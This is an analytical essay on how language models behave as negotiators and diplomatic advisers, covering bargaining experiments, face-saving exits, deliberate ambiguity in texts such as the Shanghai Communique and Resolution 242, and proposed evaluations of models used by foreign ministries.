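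MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two negotiating agents. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It reached favorable deals and left its partners satisfied.

The participants worded their own instructions, so the warm ones may also have been better written in other ways. The agents never met again with a shared history, and their models date from early 2025. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less under an extreme imbalance of power, because a side with poor alternatives will keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

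Being warm to someone is also different from helping them save face. Belmar could send Arda's president a friendly, grateful letter full of questions about the reef, and the president would still break the vow by leaving. The fish survey would let the president save face even if the letter were curt, because it gives the president another reason to leave.

The competition came closer to measuring loss of face when it measured the impression each agent left on its partner. A 2006 questionnaire for such impressions, by Curhan and two colleagues, asks people whether they lost face. But Vaccaro and colleagues report only overall satisfaction, and AI agents supplied the ratings. In a separate check, such ratings correlated with people's at 0.58. That is a fair match for satisfaction in general, but the match may be worse for humiliation.

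### Who gives away too much

Older models tended to offer too much. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a specially written Bayesian program. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three without exchanging messages, and each player valued the chips differently. After every acceptance or refusal, the program revised its estimate of how much the other players valued their chips, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

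In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the greatest possible gains from trade and GPT-4o captured 62%. The Bayesian agents reached up to 80% across the versions. GPT-4o and people got similar results but made different kinds of offers. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more, up to five chips for each one they requested, and some of their proposals would have lost them money.

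Generosity worked because the groups never mixed, so the models bargained only with copies of themselves, which were generous in return. An opponent like the Bayesian agent, which asked for more chips than it offered, could probably have exploited the models. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have taught the models to avoid friction. Both models date from 2024, so the results mainly show how models of that generation bargained.

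The leading models of 2026 no longer agree to loss-making contracts by mistake. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

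On average, the models took nearly three rounds to agree, when ideal play would have taken 1.25. When models from the same company played each other, buyers captured 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. So a government that switched suppliers might get different advice on how much to concede, even if the new model were just as capable.

But the prompt mattered more than the company. Liang and Xu told each agent how much a delay would cost it, and that figure explained 90% of the variation their design produced in how the profit was divided. The owner can choose any figure, whatever a delay would really cost. If an official tells a model that Arda "cannot afford to wait", the model may make Belmar a more generous offer even though the official never decided to make one.

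An adviser also has to recognise when no deal is worth having. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that includes such cases. Each of 13 agents played 1,800 price negotiations against simulated opponents. Each opponent had a secret price limit, a secret level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Only some opponents revealed their stance in their messages.

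In TERMS-Bench, the leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, so the agreement rate no longer distinguishes them. They still differed in how much they gained, how well they used the opponent's messages and how accurately they estimated the opponent's secrets. To find a model's weakness, the testers could replay a negotiation and tell the model either what a perfect observer would have inferred or the secrets themselves. If the model then does much better, it had misjudged the opponent, and if it does no better, it doesn't know how to use the information. The same method could test how models handle face-saving, with a president's fear of humiliation as the secret, but the opponent's payoff in TERMS-Bench depends only on the price.

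### Agreements that fail in practice

After Kennedy and Khrushchev reached an agreement, they had to carry out a series of promises over months. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied what happens after models appear to agree. Two agents shared a limited stock of resources, which each needed for its own projects. Each could send up to five messages, and then both bought what they wanted at the same time. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply, both got nothing.

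Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 2,880 rounds. Purchases exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% when the agents' goals conflicted most. Each model could find the best joint plan when it saw all the information and worked alone, so poor arithmetic does not explain the failures. Yao and colleagues found that agents stuck to early proposals, settled for equal splits when another split would have left both better off, and lost track of what they had promised.

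Talking still helped a lot. When goals conflicted most, the agents achieved 63.2% of the best joint result with messages and 18.0% without. After a failed round, the next one produced a positive score 83.3% of the time, but a crisis may not allow a second attempt. If Arda withdraws its ships on Monday and a model drafting Belmar's orders has lost track of Belmar's promise to withdraw the same day, Arda's president will look duped as well as defeated, and the next face-saving exit will be harder to arrange.

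### Why models yield in trade but not in a nuclear crisis

No model in Payne's nuclear tournament chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which is hard to reconcile with the generosity of the traders above. Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.2 played in that tournament and was also one of the nine models that agreed on 98.9% of supply contracts.

The objectives explain much of this behavior. In the trading experiments, an acceptable deal left both sides better off than no deal, whereas the nuclear game offered no settlement. The patience result from the supply contracts also suggests that models respond strongly to stated goals.

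But the models' objectives can't explain the excesses in either setting. Models in trade sometimes accepted losses that their goals gave them no reason to accept, and models in the nuclear game refused even a symbolic gesture that would have given up almost nothing. Both behaved more like caricatures of their roles, the accommodating merchant and the unbending statesman, than like players pursuing their objectives. Claude, for instance, justified one escalation by arguing that it was a declining great power and that "accepting their territorial gains would trigger cascade effects globally". This argument expresses a worry about face and is familiar from the strategic literature.

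*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) provides better evidence on roles. Copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 second-hand items and homes in English and in Korean. Some buyers were told to concede readily, some to be headstrong, and some neither. The table shows how often they reached a deal.

| Buyer's instructions | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
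| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

A short description of the role raised the agreement rate in English from 25.0% to 98.6%. But when the seller was in no hurry, the cooperative buyers paid, on average, a price 94% of the way from their own target to the seller's, partly because they were following instructions to concede.

Models do not always give way in trade. When the buyers without instructions faced an unhurried seller in English, they failed to reach a deal in 32 of 36 negotiations and walked out of 28 of those 32. Eom and Khandwekar report that these buyers treated their target price as an absolute limit. A model briefed on a government's aims for a negotiation might be just as inflexible if it treated those aims as minimum terms.

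*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) describes simulated negotiations over rules that range from hard bargaining in which nobody moves to a cascade of concessions, depending on the model and the set-up. In one of the cascades, a company accepted a framework that others favoured and explained that it gave "the legal certainty required to protect our market-making revenue". The model created a face-saving exit by presenting its own side's concession as a gain, which is easier than creating one for a rival.

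The names of the options may have mattered too. Payne's scale labels the symbolic gesture "Minimal Concession". The neutral step next to it, which models did sometimes choose, is called "Return to Start Line", which describes where the troops go without indicating who lost. Wording affected models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, so this explanation is plausible. But the options in the nuclear game differed in both wording and how much they conceded, so the two effects can't be separated.

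A fair test would keep the payoffs fixed and change the story around them. The tester would describe the same bargain as a merchant's sale or a president's withdrawal, call the same step a "concession" or an "adjustment", and tell the model either to maximise its points or to prevail, which gives eight versions. If the objective is the main cause of how often the model concedes, changing it should make the largest difference, and a model told to maximise points should concede about as often when playing a president as when playing a merchant.

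### A direct test of face

None of these experiments penalizes a player for being seen to lose. The bargainers have no voters, no allies and no vows to break, so an insulting offer has the same payoff as a tactful one at the same price. The nearest measure, in the Korean study, covers only polite phrasing, which is a small part of a face-saving exit. Another model labelled remarks that threatened a partner's face and words that softened the threat. Sellers softened 11.7% of the threatening remarks in Korean and 3.6% in English. The researchers only spot-checked these labels, and they treat them as descriptive, not as an explanation for the higher agreement rate.

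The earlier arithmetic could be used for a direct test. A model would advise Belmar, using a briefing that includes the Arda president's vow but doesn't hint that face is the problem. It would write a public proposal and could also write a private message. A simulated president would accept if the loss of substance and the humiliation added up to less than 6.

Humiliation is the difficult part to measure, because a program cannot do it by counting polite words. A panel of people would read only the public text and the vow, then judge whether Arda's president had backed down under pressure. Humiliation would be 5 if nearly all of them thought so and 1 if almost none did. Some panelists should be told that they are Arda's voters and others that they are its allies, since a text may satisfy one group and alarm the other.

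| Version of the briefing | What a good adviser would do |
|---|---|
| Vow, substance costs 3 | Offer an exit with an independent public reason |
| No vow, substance costs 3 | Ask plainly, and give nothing away |
| Vow, substance costs 7 | Make a real concession, since no exit is enough |
| Vow, and Belmar's president has vowed to win the reef | Find wording that both can defend, or move part of the deal to the private message |

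The second and third versions matter because a model that has merely learned to suggest surveys and joint commissions would suggest one every time. The tester should also subtract points for any needless concession by Belmar, and fail any public text that mentions Arda's need for a dignified way out. Experienced diplomats should answer the same briefings, and the panel should judge the texts without knowing who wrote them. If the diplomats often failed too, a model's failure would reflect the difficulty of the task more than a limitation of models.

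## Deliberate ambiguity

A fish survey gives Arda a way out only as long as nobody says what the survey is for. Arda's voters can then see it as science, while Belmar's can see it as a victory. Deliberate ambiguity means keeping both readings open on purpose. A costly signal does the opposite, because the sender wants its rival to see only one plausible reading.

### Ambiguity and similar practices

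Suppose Arda has a powerful ally, Calder, and Belmar wants to know whether Calder would fight for the reef. Calder can keep Belmar guessing in several ways.

| Practice | What Calder does | What Belmar cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Promises to respond to a "serious" attack | Where "serious" begins |
| Double meaning | Says it "stands by the treaty", which could be a promise to fight or only to consult | Which meaning Calder intends |
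| Silence | Refuses to answer | Whether Calder has a policy at all |
| Bluff | Says it will fight after deciding not to | Whether the statement is true |
| Unpredictability | Reacts harshly to one incident and ignores the next | What Calder will do next time |
| Threat that leaves something to chance | Sends warships to escort Arda's through crowded waters | Whether an accident will start a war |

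Vagueness, double meanings and silence can all serve as deliberate ambiguity because they leave Calder's position open to interpretation. A bluff, by contrast, is a clear but false statement. An unpredictable government may also speak clearly and still leave its rivals unsure of its next move, as Gemini tried to do in Payne's nuclear crises. The threat that leaves something to chance comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. To make one, Calder only has to convince Belmar that its convoy might start a war by accident, not that it would choose war. Belmar can fully understand this threat without knowing whether war will follow.

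*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) defines vague words by their borderline cases. "Noonish" is vague, while "between 11.56 and 12.04" is precise. It discusses the economist Barton Lipman's result that vague language can never do better than precise language when speaker and hearer want the same thing. In his model, a vague speaker sometimes uses one word and sometimes another for the same fact. If one word works better, the speaker should always use it, and if both work equally well, they lose nothing by settling on one.

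Diplomacy may therefore be vague because governments and their audiences want different things. Égré and Spector offer another explanation, which is that speakers who are unsure can convey more with a vague word. A listener who hears "around 40 ships" learns that numbers close to 40 are the most likely, but wouldn't learn this from "between 30 and 50". An adviser to Belmar should consider both that Calder may be vague as a strategy and that it may not have decided.

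### One statement for two audiences

Calder worries that Belmar may attack if it thinks Calder will stay out, and that Arda may provoke Belmar if it is sure of Calder's help.

Let *q* be the chance that Calder intervenes. Suppose Belmar gains 6 by seizing the reef if Calder stays out and loses 9 if Calder fights. Attacking is worth

6(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 6 − 15*q*,

so Belmar holds back if it puts *q* at 0.4 or more. Suppose Arda is thinking of building a fort on the reef, which gains it 4 if Calder backs it and loses it 6 if Calder does not. Building is worth

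4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 6,

so Arda holds back if it puts *q* at 0.6 or less.

A statement that both governments read as a 0.5 chance of intervention restrains them both. Suppose an official summarises the statement. If the summary reads "Calder will defend Arda" and both governments raise their estimate to 0.9, Arda builds the fort. If the summary reads "Calder has made no commitment" and they lower their estimate to 0.1, Belmar attacks.

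The two governments may also read the same words differently, since ambiguity encourages wishful reading. If Belmar takes them to mean 0.3 and Arda takes them to mean 0.7, each believes what it would like to be true, and Calder ends up with both the attack and the fort.

Calder could restrain both governments without leaving either in doubt by promising to defend Arda unless Arda builds a fort. But Calder would have to list every provocation in advance. Arda could look for one missing from the list, and Belmar could stage an incident and claim that Arda had broken the condition. Vague wording makes both governments less confident about how far they can go.

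*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a similar problem, in which one enemy would attack a country if it were weak and another would attack pre-emptively if it were growing strong. Whether the country can keep both uncertain of its strength depends on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

Deterrence of this kind works by making each audience unsure. Constructive ambiguity is instead meant to let parties sign the same text even though they disagree about what it requires, and each party can be quite confident in its own reading.

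### Taiwan and the verb "acknowledges"

American policy on Taiwan contains both kinds of ambiguity. The deterrent kind concerns whether the United States would fight. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for arms sales and for keeping the US capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it doesn't commit the United States to using that capacity. The usual explanation is the same as in the example, with Beijing as Belmar and Taipei as Arda, since Taipei might declare formal independence.

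A summary saying that the United States "has no commitment to defend Taiwan" would be accurate about treaties, since the defence treaty ended in 1980. But it would mislead a reader in Beijing, because it omits the possibility of intervention that the policy relies on. Checking the summary for false statements would not catch this omission.

The constructive ambiguity concerns who owns Taiwan. In the *Shanghai Communique* (1972), issued at the end of President Nixon's visit to China, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and says it "does not challenge that position". Acknowledging a view can mean accepting it or only noting that somebody holds it. The American broadcaster PBS points out that the sentence also avoids the question of who should govern this one China. According to the Congressional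 Research Service (2013), none of the joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982 explicitly stated Taiwan's sovereign status.

Translation nearly upset this arrangement. The English text of the *Joint Communique* (1979), which established diplomatic relations, again used "acknowledges". *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979), a White House official's memo written two days after the communique took effect, reported that the Chinese verb had changed. It had gone from *jen shih tao*, roughly "to be aware", in the 1972 text to *cheng-jen*, which can mean "to recognise" or "to admit". Oksenberg expected linguists to call the new verb a stronger acceptance of Beijing's position.

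Officials in Washington had worked entirely from the English. American diplomats in Beijing noticed the change late on 15 December, the day of the announcement, but Chinese officials assured them that it made no difference, and several dictionaries supported this. Oksenberg prepared three replies in case anyone objected: that both sides had negotiated in English, that the United States had signed nothing, and that the British had used the same Chinese verb in their own communiqué and also translated it as "acknowledge".

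A model translating the sentence into Chinese today would have to choose between the same verbs, and either would pass an ordinary accuracy check. A good adviser would tell the official that the choice affects what the United States appears to have conceded.

### Resolution 242

In June 1967, Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) called for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the phrase has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", Israel could read the resolution as letting it keep some of them. The preamble supports full withdrawal, since it stresses that states may not acquire territory by war. A later clause supports Israel's reading, since it gives every state a right to "secure and recognized boundaries", which need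 not be the old ones.

The record of the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows that the delegates knew about the gap. India's representative said his country understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories" and would vote on that basis, though he didn't rule out border adjustments by mutual agreement. Syria's representative, who had no vote, rejected the draft and quoted a press report that Israel "could live" with it because it specified neither a timetable nor a return to the earlier lines.

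Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, said he regarded the wording as clear. He then added, "All of us, no doubt, have our own views and interpretations and understandings." The Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

Nigeria's representative explained that a more explicit draft, proposed by Nigeria, India and Mali, had failed because the parties to the dispute weren't ready to cooperate with an envoy appointed under it. Without an ambiguous resolution, there would probably have been none. The ambiguity has left governments arguing about the missing word ever since.

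The French version has "des territoires occupés", most naturally read as "from the occupied territories". Fanack's reference page *UNSC Resolution 242* contrasts Israel's reading with that of almost all other UN members, who take the resolution to cover all the territory. Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* notes that the Council voted on the English text. A model given only the French text could therefore describe the resolution fluently and accurately but miss the dispute.

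### The case against ambiguity

The main danger of deliberate ambiguity is miscalculation. Through most of July 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, declined to say whether Britain would fight alongside France and Russia. He wanted to worry Germany without emboldening his partners. German leaders kept hoping Britain would stay neutral, and Grey gave their ambassador a plain warning only on 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Historians disagree about whether an earlier warning would have stopped Germany.

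Ambiguity can also stop working as the balance of power changes. In the example, Belmar attacks unless *q* is at least 6/(6 + *L*), where *L* is what it loses if Calder fights. When *L* is 9, that threshold is 0.4. If Belmar builds up its forces and *L* falls to 4, the threshold rises to 0.6, and only a shared reading of exactly 0.6 restrains both governments. If *L* falls to 3, no shared reading restrains both. Richard Haass and David Sacks argued similarly in 2020 that China had become too strong for ambiguity to deter it from attacking Taiwan, and that the United States should say openly that it would respond to an attack.

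A further objection is that ambiguity can weaken a threat's credibility. A government that has promised nothing definite faces only a small audience cost if it drops its position. As the section on signals explained, small audience costs encourage rivals to test a threat. Each time Calder does not respond to an incident, Belmar and Arda may both lower their estimates, and Calder would need a firmer statement to bring them back to 0.5.

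### A formal case for ambiguity

The strongest formal defence of ambiguity concerns hidden weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that may attack a small one. The small power can try to build advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. A dovish big power never attacks, a hawkish one always attacks, and an opportunist attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed.

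Refusing inspections can reduce the spread of weapons, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage to the small power if it is unarmed and 4 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs the equivalent of 1.2 units and succeeds half the time. With inspections, the big power attacks an unarmed state with probability 0.5, since both hawks and opportunists attack, and an armed one with probability 0.2. Without a programme, the small power expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5. With one, it expects to lose 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if the programme succeeds and 5 if it fails, an average of 2.9. Adding the cost of the programme brings the total to 4.1, which is less than 5, so the small power tries to arm.

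Now suppose there are no inspections, and doubt makes some opportunists hold back, so that the chance of attack is 0.4 whether or not the small power is armed. The small power loses 4 without a programme and the same amount with one (0.4 × 7 + 1.2). It no longer gains by arming, so it may not try. It also loses slightly less than the 4.1 it loses with inspections.

The small power can't give up arming altogether, because the big power would then have too little reason to wonder whether it is armed. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, a normal small power arms only some of the time, whereas with full disclosure it would always try to. Their model also includes a "crazy" type that might share weapons with terrorists. Even an armed state may therefore stay quiet, because the big power could take an announcement as a sign of the crazy type and attack.

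Doves and hawks in the big power always do at least as well with ambiguity as with inspections, because inspections would not change their decision. Under ambiguity, opportunists sometimes attack a state that turns out to be armed, but they still prefer ambiguity if weapons are expensive enough that it discourages the small power from arming. If weapons are cheap, some opportunists would rather have inspections, and a tough message demanding inspections makes the small power more likely to arm.

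Baliga and Sjöström's own example shows the risk of deliberate ambiguity. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he feared that doing so would encourage his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003. Their model supports the general idea that doubt can substitute for arms, but it doesn't cover vague promises to defend an ally, so Calder would need a different model to decide how vague to be about Arda.

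### How models read vague positions

No experiment seems to have tested whether models preserve deliberate ambiguity in diplomatic texts. Two searches of a large archive of research papers found none, though a wider search might find one. The closest evidence comes from elections.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash) to explain where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Each prompt included a passage on the party's position. In one condition, another model had rewritten the passage to make it vague, so a good answer would tell the user that the position was unclear.

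In the German results, the models' overall score fell from 97% with clear passages to 85% with vague ones. They disclosed the limits of the evidence only 61% of the time, avoided unsupported claims 76% of the time and represented the position correctly 81% of the time. Peters and colleagues conclude that the models often read a stance into a passage that did not support one.

The models did even worse, at 80%, when two passages contradicted each other. GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first, while Claude mentioned both without fully covering either. A ministry that gave India's and Israel's readings of Resolution 242 to a model that adopts the first passage might get back only one of them.

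What a model has learned about a party may affect how it interprets that party's vague statements. When Peters and colleagues replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", most parties' scores on vague passages rose slightly. Models also softened strong political language, especially that of parties far from the centre. A model summarising a hostile government's note could similarly remove a carefully chosen hint of menace.

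Three other models did the scoring and no human checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The vagueness was also artificial because a computer produced it by blurring a clear position, whereas a foreign ministry chooses which readings to leave open.

Language models also struggle to list the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested open models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models were overconfident when judging whether a sentence was ambiguous and often missed its alternative meanings. When told to look for several meanings, they tended to produce far-fetched ones. Larger models and those trained to reason did better, so newer models have probably improved.

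*PolERo* (2026) studied how politicians evade questions in Romanian. It found that machine translation preserved enough meaning to separate broad kinds of answer, but distorted the cues that distinguish one ambivalent answer from another, which may be the cues a diplomat cares about most.

### Hints

People sometimes speak indirectly so that they can deny what they meant. In *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (2008), Steven Pinker and two colleagues gave the example of a driver who hints at a bribe. A corrupt officer can accept the hint, while an honest one has no proof of an offence. Belmar's envoy could do the same by remarking over dinner that fish stocks near the reef deserve study. Talks can begin if Arda is interested, and if it isn't, Belmar can deny having made an offer.

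Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understand implied answers in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023). In one item, a person who is asked whether they left fingerprints replies, "I wore gloves", and the model has to say whether this means yes or no. Models trained to follow individual instructions did much better than others. But every item has one correct answer, so models score well by deciding what the speaker meant. The envoy's remark is useful because it leaves its meaning open, and a model that reports it as "Belmar has proposed a joint survey" removes that ambiguity.

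Readers can also agree on what a message says but differ over its audience. *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (Sharma and Bhatt, 2026) analysed people's labels for 5,000 social media posts by American politicians. The labellers almost always agreed, but agreement about the intended audience was 1.79 percentage points lower for posts about constituency matters than for attacks on opponents. The difference is small, but diplomats also address several audiences at once, so a test of models should cover whom a statement is for as well as what it says.

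### Measuring how open a text is

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, developed a way to measure ambiguity called DELTA. Readers see a rule and a concrete case, and say whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The two answers give each reader a score *x* between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the reader is sure that the rule permits the case, 0 if sure that it does not, and 0.5 if the two answers conflict. If the average across readers is *m*, the ambiguity for that case is

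4*m*(1 − *m*),

and the rule's score is the average over all the cases. If 27 of 30 readers are sure that a rule permits something and 3 are sure that it does not, *m* is 0.9 and the ambiguity is 0.36. An even split gives 1, the maximum.

A score of 1 can mean that every reader is torn, or that half are sure of one answer and half of the other. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the score into doubt within readers and disagreement between them. Calder wants Belmar and Arda both to be in doubt, which is the kind of ambiguity the first part measures. Resolution 242 passed because governments disagreed about its meaning while each remained confident, so the second part applies there.

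Models can take the place of human readers, which makes the method cheap. GPT-5 wrote the cases and created opposed characters, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as each character. Dong and colleagues compared the results with human answers on 20 campus speech policies, using real controversies as cases and 30 people per policy. The model and human rankings had only a moderate correlation of 0.48.

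Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse, even when the prompt told it to imagine people disagreeing. On policies that Dong and colleagues designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order, while DELTA identified the ambiguous ones. They built this set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary texts. Still, an official who asks a model "Is this statement ambiguous?" should not rely on the answer. It would be better to ask the model to apply the statement to ten specific incidents from each government's point of view.

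Dong and colleagues also tested whether ambiguity wins support. In four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, vaguer proposals were no better than clearer ones at attracting both main opinion groups. They then examined compromise statements that an AI system had written for small groups in Britain. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements and more were lukewarm or neutral, while the share who disagreed barely changed.

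This is evidence that vague wording doesn't bring people together, at least among the public. Diplomats are in a different position, because the delegates in 1967 risked having no resolution, while members of the public lose nothing by rejecting a vague proposal. A government may also accept a text with little enthusiasm, which can be enough for an agreement.

### Does training for helpfulness flatten ambiguity?

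Training models to give clear, helpful answers may make them resolve ambiguity they should keep. Human raters may prefer answers that take a position, in which case training would reward models for choosing one reading. Peters and colleagues suggest that such training may amplify the overconfidence they found, but they did not test this.

Some of their results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. When they removed the relevant passage, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time, so a model trained to be helpful can still withhold an answer. It may find a missing answer easier to recognise than a vague one. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that a model explaining a privacy policy may repeat terms such as "reasonable measures" without clarifying them. Keeping the vague wording is a fault in an explanation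 for customers, though it could be the right way to handle a diplomatic text.

There are other explanations. A summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. The user may ask for a position, as in *Polistemics*. The results on Chinese sentences suggest that some models fail to detect the second meaning.

The cleanest test is the one suggested earlier for escalation, which compares an open model before and after training on human ratings. Both versions would summarise the same statements, with a few worked examples in the prompt because the earlier version may not follow instructions well. The hypothesis gains support if the later version's summaries rule out more possible readings of the statements. If both versions' summaries rule out equally many, the cause is something else.

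A good answer also depends on who will read it. A minister needs to know that Calder's statement has two readings, that both seem intentional, and what each would imply. The press release replying to Calder should leave both readings open. Repeating the vague phrase to the minister without explaining it is as much a failure as explaining it in the press release.

### Comparing the readings before and after

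DELTA suggests a way to test this. The testers would start with Calder's statement and a list of incidents, such as an unprovoked landing by Belmar, a blockade, and an attack after Arda builds a fort. Two groups of readers, one taking Belmar's side and the other Arda's, would estimate the chance that Calder intervenes in each incident. A model would then summarise the statement, translate it or reply to it, and new readers would estimate the chances again from the model's text alone.

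The table shows possible results for a single incident. The ambiguity score treats each estimate as a reader's *x* and gives the two groups equal weight.

| Text | Belmar's estimate | Arda's estimate | Ambiguity score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Both hold back |
| "Calder will defend Arda" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Arda builds the fort |
| "Calder has made no commitment" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | Belmar attacks |
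| A reworded but still vague version | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.00 | Arda builds and Belmar attacks |

The reworded version has the same ambiguity score as the original but fails with both audiences. The original's score is all doubt, while the reworded version's is 0.84 doubt and 0.16 disagreement between the audiences. The testers should therefore report each audience's estimate rather than rely on the total.

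For a translation, the second group of readers should be native speakers of the other language, who could show whether *cheng-jen* reads as a larger concession than "acknowledges". *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes a related set-up where English-speaking and German-speaking agents play a diplomacy game through machine translation. For a reply, the testers should also check whether the reply puts one reading on record. If Belmar's envoy has only hinted at a survey, a note thanking Belmar for its "proposal" forces Belmar to confirm or deny that it made one.

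Some of the texts should be clear promises that the model ought to keep clear, because otherwise a model that made every text vague would score well. Others should be vague by mistake, so that the right response is to ask the author what they meant. The testers should run each text with real country names and with invented ones, to see whether the model fills gaps with information from its training data. Professional translators and diplomats should do the same tasks, since people also drop possible meanings when they shorten a text.

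Producing ambiguity needs a separate test. The rewritten passages in *Polistemics* show that a model can make a clear text vague when told to, but Calder needs wording that leads two audiences to particular estimates of the chance that it will intervene. Testers could give a model the two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6, and ask it to draft the statement. They would then have readers on each side estimate that chance, and count how often both estimates fell between the thresholds. In some versions, Belmar's threshold should be above Arda's, so that no shared reading can work. A good adviser would then tell Calder to stop looking for better wording and consider a clear conditional promise.

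## Models as advisers in a crisis

A model can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Suppose a message from Belmar reaches Arda's foreign ministry overnight. A model summarises it along with the day's other cables, estimates what Belmar intends, lists what Arda could do and drafts a reply. Arda's president still decides, but relies on the model's summary, estimate and list of options.

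Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If Belmar's message contains an important qualification, and each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of preserving it, the qualification survives all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). An official could restore it by checking the original message, but ministries use models partly because officials don't have time to read everything.

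### What ministries use models for

The US State Department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, a page from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for the department's AI tools. At five minutes each, reading one day's cables would take 525 hours. The fund invested $18.2 million to save diplomats time on research and writing, much of it for cables, according to its *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*.

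The US State Department launched its chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that by June 2026 it had over 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) mentions an AI "briefing companion" that staff heading to embassies already use. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2025), diplomats also use AI to analyse media narratives, translate, and draft speeches and bilateral agreements.

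The US military uses models on a larger scale. Its AI office (CDAO, 2026) reports that over 1.6 million personnel used the GenAI.mil platform in its first six months. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists planning and policy among the unclassified work that the military's version of ChatGPT supports.

These sources are all American, and they mostly describe routine work rather than advice on whether to threaten another state. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that governments have reasons to hide their most sensitive uses of models and that vendors have commercial reasons to say little. The public record therefore shows that diplomats use models for research and writing, but not whether they use them to estimate a rival's resolve.

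The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. In a fictional Belfer Center scenario, an AI platform condenses hours or days of analysis, and the US secretary of state approves a statement that supports freedom of navigation without naming China. The omission is deliberate ambiguity, though drafting such a statement may look like routine writing.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest test of models as advisers on nuclear policy is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, drawing on research and on data about past crises. They removed details that tied a scenario to one historical case. For each scenario, the model has to say what the acting state should do.

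| Subject | Scenarios | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | Do not escalate; threaten conventional force; use it; threaten nuclear force; use it |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate; do not cooperate |
| Non-proliferation (another state's nuclear programme) | 25 | No, middle or high intervention |
| Proliferation (the acting state's own programme) | 25 | Pursue nuclear weapons; do not pursue them |

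The researchers varied the acting state and added sentences to the scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, giving 380,560 answers. The models, several of which now have successors, included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 4.5.

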